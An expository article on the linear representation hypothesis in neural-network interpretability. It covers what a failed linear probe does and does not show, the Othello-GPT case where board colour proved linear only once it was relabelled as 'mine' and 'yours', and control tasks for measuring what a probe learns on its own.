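# The linear representation hypothesis and what a failed linear probe shows about a missing feature

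## Features as directions, and what probes are meant to test

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode a property of their input, such as whether a sentence is about cats, as a direction in the space of their internal states. Researchers who study the insides of language models rely heavily on this idea because directions are easy to look for. They can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the property from the network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, many of them conclude that the network represents the property.

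There is less agreement about what to conclude when the classifier fails. The common conclusion that the network does not represent the property at all depends on a fairly strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this list as a vector that represents a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. This activation space is a plane for a layer with two neurons, but has thousands of dimensions for a layer of a large language model.

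Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a first rough encoding of the token and its position. It then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at a single token. Both parts read the running vector and add their output to it, leaving what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, write the residual stream after layer n as a plain sum, where h₀ is the embedding, A stands for the output of an attention part and M for the output of an MLP:

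hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

The word "feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized the hypothesis, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the network expresses it. This definition works well for features a network has, but it can't describe a missing feature, because anything without a structure in activation space would not count as a feature.

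*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) avoids the problem by treating a feature as a function of the text alone, which exists whether or not any network encodes it. This definition needs to be extended because, as Smith (2024) points out in the essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a computation may need variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output, such as the counter in a program's loop. So for failed probes, a feature is a property of the input or a variable of the computation that a network may or may not encode.

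### A linear probe in two dimensions

In an example from Garg and colleagues, a layer with two neurons represents two features of a text, whether it is about cats and whether it is happy. The layer stores "cat" along the direction (1/2, √3/2), roughly (0.5, 0.87), and "happy" along the direction (1, 0). A text with both features gets the sum of the two, about (1.5, 0.87).

A linear probe is another list of numbers, as long as the activation vector. To read a feature, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product. The probe for "cat" is (0, 2/√3), or about (0, 1.15), and the probe for "happy" is (1, −1/√3), or about (1, −0.58). Applied to the four possible texts, they give these scores:

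| Text | Activations | Cat probe | Happy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 |
| Happy only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1 |

The direction that stores "happy" and the probe that reads it are different vectors. If a researcher used the storage direction (1, 0) as the probe, a gloomy text about cats would score 0.5 for happiness, because the "happy" and "cat" storage directions overlap. The proper probe is perpendicular to the "cat" direction, so cat content doesn't affect its score.

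In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. The researcher runs the network on many labelled texts, records the activations, and, without changing the network, adjusts the probe's numbers until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe also needs a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a score counts as a yes. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used in training. A probe fails if its accuracy on these texts stays near chance or well below that of a richer probe.

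The richer probe is usually a small neural network with a layer between its input and output, and it can detect features that no linear probe can. One example is "exactly one of cat and happy", the XOR of the two, which is true of the middle two rows of the table and false of the outer two. The activations of the two true rows average to (0.75, 0.43), and so do those of the two false rows. A linear probe's score for an average is the average of its scores, so the true rows and the false rows must have the same average score, and no threshold can separate them. A non-linear probe can compute the cat score and the happy score, then take the absolute value of their difference.

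A feature is decodable by a class of probes if a probe in that class can predict it from the activations. Decodability is a weak property. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that activations can contain leftover information that later layers never use.

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations in the middle of a run and watch the output. In the example above, adding (1, 0) to the activations of the cat-only text turns (0.5, 0.87) into (1.5, 0.87), which raises the happy score to 1 and leaves the cat score unchanged. If the network then continues the text more cheerfully, a later part of the network uses that direction. The best-known case in a large model is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude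 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

Researchers can also intervene by removing a feature. They subtract the component of the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If it does, that is evidence that the network uses the feature. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show the feature was unused, because the network may hold a second copy of it or reach the same result by another route.

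### The hypothesis and the usual reason for it

The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are vectors that a network learns for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This suggested that a single direction led from male words to the corresponding female ones.

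The finding is not quite as general as its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) compares two tests of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Accuracy was about 75% on the original style of analogy test, but below 30% on a larger test with more kinds of relation.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues generalized the observation into a hypothesis about neural networks. They proposed that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength, as in the cat example. They stress that only the last step, from features to activations, is linear. Determining whether raw text is about cats may take any amount of non-linear computation. They also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which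 greatly affects how to interpret a failed probe. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The usual argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that a layer reads its input through matrix multiplication. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices, and an MLP begins by multiplying it by another. Each row of such a matrix takes a dot product with the activations, as a linear probe does. So if an earlier layer has stored "cat" along a direction, a neuron in the next layer needs only the right row of weights to respond to cats. Elhage and colleagues call such a feature linearly accessible, and observe that the next layer could not pick out a non-linearly encoded feature in a single step. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*,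 Bereska and Gavves (2024) likewise argue that a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode.

Elhage and colleagues give two more reasons to expect linear codes. Simple algorithms tend to produce them, since a neuron that compares its input with a template fires more strongly the better the match. A network that has learned how to use a direction may also be able to use it on inputs quite unlike the ones it learned from.

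These arguments are about efficiency. A transformer has many layers and could use two of them to read a non-linear code, though one may be enough. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry and multiplies by a second matrix, which is what a small non-linear probe does. With the right weights, a single MLP could therefore read a feature that no linear probe can find. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear codes can work, and offer their inefficiency as an intuition for why networks would favor linear ones.

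In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to make the hypothesis testable. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and they separately require that some procedure, linear or not, can recover the features from the sum. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. The paper predicts that, if these assumptions hold, larger autoencoders should keep finding the common features that smaller ones found. In two large models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 directions. This is good evidence that many stable directions exist, but it does not settle whether directions account for everything a network uses.

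### Strong and weak forms

That last question separates two hypotheses which often go by the same name. Smith states them as follows:

- **Weak form:** some or many of the features that networks use are directions.
- **Strong form:** all of them are, or the vast majority.

Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. A long list of linear features is weak evidence for the strong form, especially because researchers found most of them with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find directions.

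Counterexamples also affect the two forms differently. As Lee and colleagues state it, the strong form covers all features, so a single feature that a network uses but does not store as a direction would refute it. They list several published cases that they believe do so. Smith's looser wording allows a few exceptions, but not many.

No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are represented linearly, and a defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, because most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on the weak form but use it to justify methods for features that nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

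### Fixing the claim

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. In their formulation a claim about linear representation becomes definite only when it names a model, a place in the model (usually a layer), a feature and a dataset. The feature has to come with a rule that gives the correct value for each input, a measure of error and a tolerance. Write h(x) for the activations at the chosen place on input x, and y(x) for the correct value of the feature. The model linearly represents the feature there, on that dataset, if some matrix W and some offset b satisfy

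average error of W·h(x) + b as a prediction of y(x) ≤ tolerance

For a yes-or-no feature, if each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a tolerance of 0.05 means that some linear probe gets at least 95% of the inputs right.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from input to activations, from its use, the step from activations to output. This part of the definition concerns formation, which is the only step a probe tests. To show use, one must specify an intervention on the activations and show that the output changes as it would have if the feature had changed.

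Earlier work had often conflated different ideas of linearity. In 2024 Park and colleagues compared three: that pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a shared direction, that a probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They proved that the three coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths. But their theory covers only the last layer, just before the model predicts the next word, and most probing experiments use the middle layers.

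Under the new definition, a failed probe is stronger evidence against a narrower claim. The definition equates linear representation with the existence of an accurate linear probe, so a properly trained probe that fails does refute the claim that the feature is linearly represented, but only for one model, layer, dataset and way of defining the feature. The feature may still be linear two layers later, or under a slightly different description. It may also be present at the same layer in some non-linear form, which the definition doesn't cover.

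The definition is also easy to satisfy. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can succeed even on a random, untrained mapping of the input if the mapping has enough dimensions. They therefore use the phrase "linear world model" only when the features of interest account for most of the variation in the activations.

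### The inference from a failed probe

Bereska and Gavves state the reasoning about failed probes most directly. If the hypothesis holds, they write, a linear probe's failure to detect a feature suggests that the feature is absent from the model's representations. If a more complex probe then succeeds, the model contains other features that a complex function can combine into the target, while the target itself "is not explicitly represented". An explicit representation here means an internal state that stands for the feature and that later computation can read. Written out with its assumptions, the argument has four steps:

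1. Every feature that a network uses is a direction in its activation space.
2. A linear probe will find any feature that is a direction.
3. So if a linear probe fails to find a feature, the network does not represent it.
4. So if a non-linear probe succeeds where the linear one failed, it is combining simpler features that the network does represent.

The argument is strongest in the XOR example. The two-neuron layer stores only "cat" and "happy". A linear probe for "exactly one of the two" fails, while a non-linear probe succeeds by doing a subtraction that the layer never did.

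The argument is attractive because it resolves an old difficulty in choosing a probe. A powerful probe may achieve high accuracy by learning the task itself, so that its success reflects the probe more than the network. A weak probe is less likely to do this, but may miss information the network represents. Bereska and Gavves observe that under the hypothesis a weak probe misses nothing important, so linear probes could suffice in most cases and researchers would not need to worry about how complex a probe should be.

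The argument needs the strong form. If only some features are directions, a probe may fail because its feature is one of the others. Even with the strong form, the third step goes slightly too far. The first premise covers only features that the network uses, so a failed probe implies only that the network does not use the feature, at least not in the form it has at that layer. The network could still store the feature non-linearly without using it. And where the fourth step is right about a layer, the next MLP may perform the same combination as the probe and write the result into the residual stream as a new direction.

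Barez and colleagues reject the third step in practice. They count it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property, because the probe may not be expressive enough. When a linear probe fails and an MLP probe succeeds, they advise researchers to validate any interpretation carefully. Lee and colleagues also hold that a feature can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. They cite work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

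Different steps of the argument fail in different cases. Some networks appear to represent weekdays, numbers and token positions as circles, spirals and shells, which casts doubt on the premise that every feature a network uses is a direction. Chess engines cast doubt on the same premise for another reason, because a system might act on knowledge for which it has no internal state at all. Philosophers call this tacit representation.

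There are two problems with assuming that a linear probe finds every direction. First, a model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Garg and colleagues argue that linear representation and linear accessibility are therefore separate claims. Second, probes for truth and deception can learn a direction that fits their training data but fails on other data.

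The step from a failed probe to a missing feature is hardest to defend for function vectors, difficult syntax and rare factual relations, where a network performs a task although the probes find nothing. The last step, about non-linear probes, assumes that the ingredients come from the trained network, and control tasks and random networks cast doubt on that. It also assumes that a linear probe can read a combination such as XOR only if the network has computed it for some purpose, which is the assumption at issue with LLaMA-2. Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of a board game, is relevant to both of the last two steps because the probing result depended on how the researchers had described the feature.

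## Othello-GPT and the board colours a linear probe could not find

The two-neuron layer was an invented example, with "cat" and "happy" known to be the features that a non-linear probe for "exactly one of the two" would combine. With a trained network, researchers see only that a linear probe fails and a non-linear one succeeds. They have to work out whether the network encodes the feature non-linearly or encodes something simpler linearly. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

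### The first probes

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place each disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns over the discs in between, which changes their colour. A single move can therefore recolour discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

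In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists the squares in the order the players filled them. It doesn't include colours, rules, the layout of the board or whose turn it is. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both have eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and later work mostly uses the second.

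After training, the second version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Whether a move is legal depends on which discs stand where, so the researchers looked for the state of the board in the network's activations. They trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. Linear probes on an untrained network did only somewhat worse, at 26.7% to 28.9%.

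Li and colleagues then used a small neural network with one hidden layer as the probe. Its error rate fell from 11.3% after Othello-GPT's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe had an error rate above 25%. The probe was therefore probably not working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, which is the worry that control tasks address.

Next the researchers tested whether the network uses the information the probe had found. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations, rather than the network's weights, in small steps until the probe classified one chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. They needed this method because a non-linear probe doesn't supply a single direction to add to the activations. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information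 about the original board.

If the edit works, the network should predict moves that are legal on the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the moves it had wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, where the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

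### Two readings of the result

These results seemed to contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The network used the colours, and they were not just leftover information, because changing them changed the moves. But no linear probe could find them, and Li and colleagues wrote that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post of March 2023, Nanda gave two possible explanations for the result. The network might have a fundamentally non-linear representation that its later layers could use directly, or it might have a linear representation of simpler, more natural features, from which the probe computed the colours. Nanda had expected the second explanation, which is the fourth step of the argument about failed probes, to be right, but he regarded the successful edits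 as moderate evidence for the first.

According to Nanda, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted on record that the probe was computing colours from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello study, thought the representation itself was non-linear. This case is better evidence for the hypothesis than most of its successes, because informed people disagreed about the outcome beforehand.

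### From black and white to mine and yours

Before turning to probes, Nanda changed the last move of a game so that a certain square was no longer legal. He then copied the activations of single neurons from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the original prediction. One neuron in layer 5 recovered about 75% of the difference between the two predictions.

On odd-numbered moves, when black plays, this neuron responded to a white disc on one particular square with a black disc diagonally behind it. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours reversed. For the player about to move, both patterns are an opponent's disc with one of their own discs behind it. If the square in front of the opponent's disc is empty, the player can legally move there. The pattern was present in nearly all of the neuron's strong responses but did not always produce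 one.

Nanda trained one linear probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Both were nearly perfect, and they were almost exact negatives of each other. This suggested why the linear probes trained on all moves had failed. Such a probe needs a single direction for "black", but in this network that direction reverses with every turn.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tested the idea more systematically on Li and colleagues' network. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, and trained linear probes on all moves together. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly, with layers numbered as in the paper.

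| Layer | Linear: black, white, empty | Non-linear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear colour probe levels off at about 75% accuracy. With the new labels, a linear probe reaches 99.6%, slightly higher than the non-linear colour probe's best of 98.7%.

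The last column is probably shifted by one row, so that its top entry, 90.9%, is the accuracy after the first layer rather than at layer 0. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the start of the residual stream, which holds only the latest move and its position in the sequence. Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere that their probe could tell empty from occupied squares there only 76.8% of the time, so it can hardly have reached 90.9% on the harder three-way task. If the column is shifted, the non-linear colour probe is between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the linear mine/yours probe at every layer where the two can be compared, roughly as expected if the non-linear probe computes colour from ownership.

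Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this representation by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 with no edit. For emptying a square, the figures were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. So adding a fixed vector worked at least as well as gradient descent through a non-linear probe. They had to edit several layers at once, perhaps because later layers can still read older information in the residual stream.

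Other parts of the network fit the same description. Some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had turned over. When they subtracted the direction for one disc, the network's predictions came closer to matching the board on which that disc had not been turned over, with an average of 0.49 errors, down from 1.69.

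The network probably has other ways to predict legal moves besides using its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few empty squares are left. But editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits.

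### Colour as a product

The relation between the two descriptions of the board is simple. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If c is the colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, then

c = m × p

| About to move | Owner of the disc | m | p | m + p | c |
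|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 (white) |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 (black) |

This is XOR in a different notation, since a disc is white when exactly one of m and p is −1.

Suppose that the four cases are equally common. Because m² and p² are always 1, colour is then uncorrelated with both ingredients:

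average of c × m = average of m² × p = average of p = 0

average of c × p = average of m × p² = average of m = 0

So neither the owner nor the turn alone gives any information about the colour. As with "cat" and "happy", a weighted sum of the two doesn't help much either.

A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units to compute the product. A ReLU unit, the kind in Li and colleagues' probe, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them give the absolute value of m + p, and the colour follows:

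|m + p| = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p)

c = |m + p| − 1

When m and p agree, their sum is +2 or −2 and c is +1. When they differ, the sum is 0 and c is −1.

The formula also suggests why Li and colleagues' edits could not show which of the two readings is right. Suppose their probe computes colour this way, and consider a black disc with black to move, so that m and p are both +1. To make the probe classify the disc as white, gradient descent has to lower m + p, and it will generally lower both terms. Lowering m pushes the disc from "mine" towards "yours", which is what the linear edit does directly. Lowering p may do little harm, because the rules for legal moves depend only on who owns which discs. An edit made through a non-linear probe can therefore succeed even if the underlying code is linear.

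### Why the linear probe stopped at 75%

The same account roughly predicts the level at which the linear colour probe got stuck. The estimate that follows is this author's own and does not come from the papers. A full game has 60 moves and each fills one square, so on average about 47% of the 64 squares are empty. Those squares are easy: partway through the first layer, Nanda and colleagues' probe already separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. If a linear colour probe gets every empty square right and guesses on the other 53%, its accuracy is

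0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735

This is close to the observed 75%, which would require the probe to be right on about 53% of occupied squares.

A linear probe could do better than guessing on those squares. A threshold on m + p would get three of the four cases right by calling a disc black only if m and p are both +1. But researchers usually train probes to minimize cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. If the four cases are equally common, a probe minimizes cross-entropy by giving black and white equal probability for every disc, which is no better than guessing.

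The estimate fits Li and colleagues' own linear probes less well. Those probes reached 79.6% on the same network, which would mean about 61% on occupied squares, and neither paper explains the difference. The extra accuracy may come partly from the four cases not being quite equally common. The opponent has always just turned over some discs, so the player about to move probably owns fewer than half of the discs on average. Whose turn it is would then be a weak clue to the colour of every disc.

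The linear colour probe's 75% accuracy is not evidence for a partial colour code. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-tested the released network and measured how much of the board one can predict from who placed each disc and how long ago, without working out which discs the players turned over. These facts gave 80% accuracy on black, white and empty, compared with 74.5% for the linear probe. On mine, yours and empty, they gave 81%, compared with 98.6% for the linear probe. That probe closed 92% of the gap between 81% and a perfect score, which the placement of discs alone cannot explain.

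Two details in Garg's results support the XOR account indirectly. First, the simple facts record who placed each disc relative to the player about to move. A linear predictor using these facts reached 80% accuracy for ownership but only 76% for colour, while a non-linear one reached about 80% for both. The same gap between linear and non-linear predictors therefore appears, on a smaller scale, without any network. Second, Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than earlier researchers had, about 4,700 per square. With this smaller set, the non-linear colour probe reached only 89%, while the linear ownership probe lost almost no accuracy. A probe that must learn a combination of features may well need more examples than one that reads a direction.

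### What nobody has tested directly

The experiments show that ownership is linearly represented and that the network uses it. They don't show how Li and colleagues' non-linear probe found the colours. Nanda speculated that the probe had extracted two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and computed their XOR, but neither the 2023 paper nor the later replications test this.

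On this account, the activations must contain whose turn it is in some form, because anyone who can decode both the colour and the owner of a disc can multiply the two to get the turn. It is less clear whether the turn has its own direction. Nanda suggested looking for one by subtracting the network's average position embedding for odd moves from its average for even moves.

With such a direction, researchers could test the XOR account by taking a working non-linear colour probe and reversing the component of the activations along the turn direction, leaving everything else unchanged. If the account is right, the probe should now classify black discs as white and white discs as black, but still recognize empty squares. The linear ownership probe should be unaffected. Researchers could also remove the ownership direction for a single square. The colour probe should then do no better than chance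 at classifying the colour of a disc on that square. If it still worked, the network would have to represent colour in some other way too.

A similar experiment has already been done with linear probes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a linear board probe with 99.4% accuracy after layer 5. After everything along the probe's directions was removed from the activations, a newly trained linear probe reached only 33%, which is chance for three labels. This is good evidence that the layer holds no second linear copy of the board. Repeating the experiment with a non-linear colour probe would show whether the layer holds a non-linear copy.

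### Replications

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and got almost the same numbers. In their eight-layer network, linear probes never exceeded 75.8% accuracy for colour but reached 99.5% for ownership. The result therefore does not depend on one training run.

Hazineh and colleagues also found cases in which a linear probe succeeds but the network apparently doesn't use the information the probe reads. A network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read ownership from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But editing a one-layer network's internal representation of the board did not change its moves in the expected way. The same kind of edit worked about as well in a four-layer network as in an eight-layer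 one. Even in the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probe's accuracy was near its peak there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that by then the network has already used the board to choose its moves.

The broadest replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello transcripts. When trained on the full set of random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On random games, the matched activations had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

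This result supports the linear code less than it may seem, because Yuan and Søgaard did not compare probes for colour and ownership. A linear map between two models shows that their activations have a similar structure, but it would exist whether both models encoded the board linearly or in the same non-linear way. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves in 24% to 38% of positions in the random test games. The result suggests that different models learn similar layouts of the board, but it does not show how they encode who owns each disc.

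Researchers now tend to treat the relative description as settled. For instance, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) labels each square from the start as belonging to the current player, the opponent or neither.

### Choosing the right feature

If the XOR account is correct, the fourth step of the argument about failed probes holds for Othello-GPT, because the non-linear probe succeeded by combining simpler features that the network does represent. The probe's success alone did not show this, since the 2022 probing results were as compatible with Wattenberg's view as with Olah's. Finding the simpler feature took a guess about better labels, prompted by a single neuron.

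The third step holds only in the narrow sense that the network does not linearly represent colour across all moves. The network does keep track of the board, though someone who had stopped at the failed probe might easily have concluded otherwise. Given whose turn it is, colour and ownership carry the same information.

Even the narrow claim depends on the dataset. On black's turns p is always +1, so colour and ownership are the same variable and a linear colour probe works. On white's turns the same probe works with its signs reversed. A linear colour probe fails only when the dataset mixes both players' turns. This illustrates why Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to name its dataset as well as its feature.

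The equation c = m × p does not determine which variable is basic, because m = c × p is also true. If a network stored colour and turn as directions instead, a linear probe would fail for ownership and a non-linear probe would find it. A network could also store all three as directions, and some XORs in LLaMA-2 are linearly readable. Ownership is the more useful variable for Othello-GPT's task because the rules are the same for both players. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that worked with colours would have to learn each pattern twice, once for black and once for white.

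If researchers may redescribe a feature whenever a linear probe fails, they might be able to explain away almost any counterexample to the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues give the example of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Nanda and colleagues conclude that which feature counts as natural may depend on the observer.

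Three things besides a high probe score support the new description of the board in Othello-GPT. It is simpler for the task the network learned, it fits the attention heads that separate one player's moves from the other's, and adding its directions to the activations changes the predicted moves as expected. A description chosen only because it made a linear probe succeed would lack this support.

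## Control tasks and random networks, where a probe succeeds on its own

A strong enough probe, given enough labelled examples, can learn to compute a feature from any activations that preserve the input. A stronger probe's success is therefore weaker evidence about the network, and researchers need checks such as running the probe on an untrained network, where it should fail. The non-linear probe for Othello-GPT's colours did fail on an untrained network.

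The fourth step of the argument about failed probes, that a successful non-linear probe combines simpler features, doesn't rule out a probe that succeeds on its own. The step can be true even of a network that has learned nothing, because the words of the input are also simpler features, and a network with random weights still passes them on.

### Random tags for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives a network's vector for one word in a sentence and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

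For the control task, they draw a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and then keep it fixed. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the data counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. The words that share a random tag have nothing else in common, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. On words that did not occur in training, it can only guess. The measure they derive from this is

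selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language network from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences. In the table, "rank 10" means the linear probe can read the activations along at most ten directions.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
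| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real task may be due to the probe's extra capacity. Even the linear probe memorizes a good deal, which is less surprising given its roughly 46,000 adjustable weights. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raises selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

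The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the non-linear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while human annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two separate clues, a plural ending and a proper name. If so, the fourth step describes this probe correctly, but the combination was computed by the probe, not read from the representation.

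Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has memorized its answers. In a harder task, the probes had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe, which takes a weighted sum of products between the entries of two words' vectors, reached 89.0% accuracy, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% with a selectivity of only 1.9. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe missed some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a non-linear probe may sometimes be the better choice.

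Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 review. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers transplant them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes beat this control by 0.28 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

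### What the control measures

Hewitt and Liang's comparison between networks shows that control tasks don't fully meet their design goal, which is that only the probe can learn them. They trained the same linear probe on each of ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. Subtracting the selectivity they report from the accuracy on the real task gives the accuracy on random tags.

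| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 |

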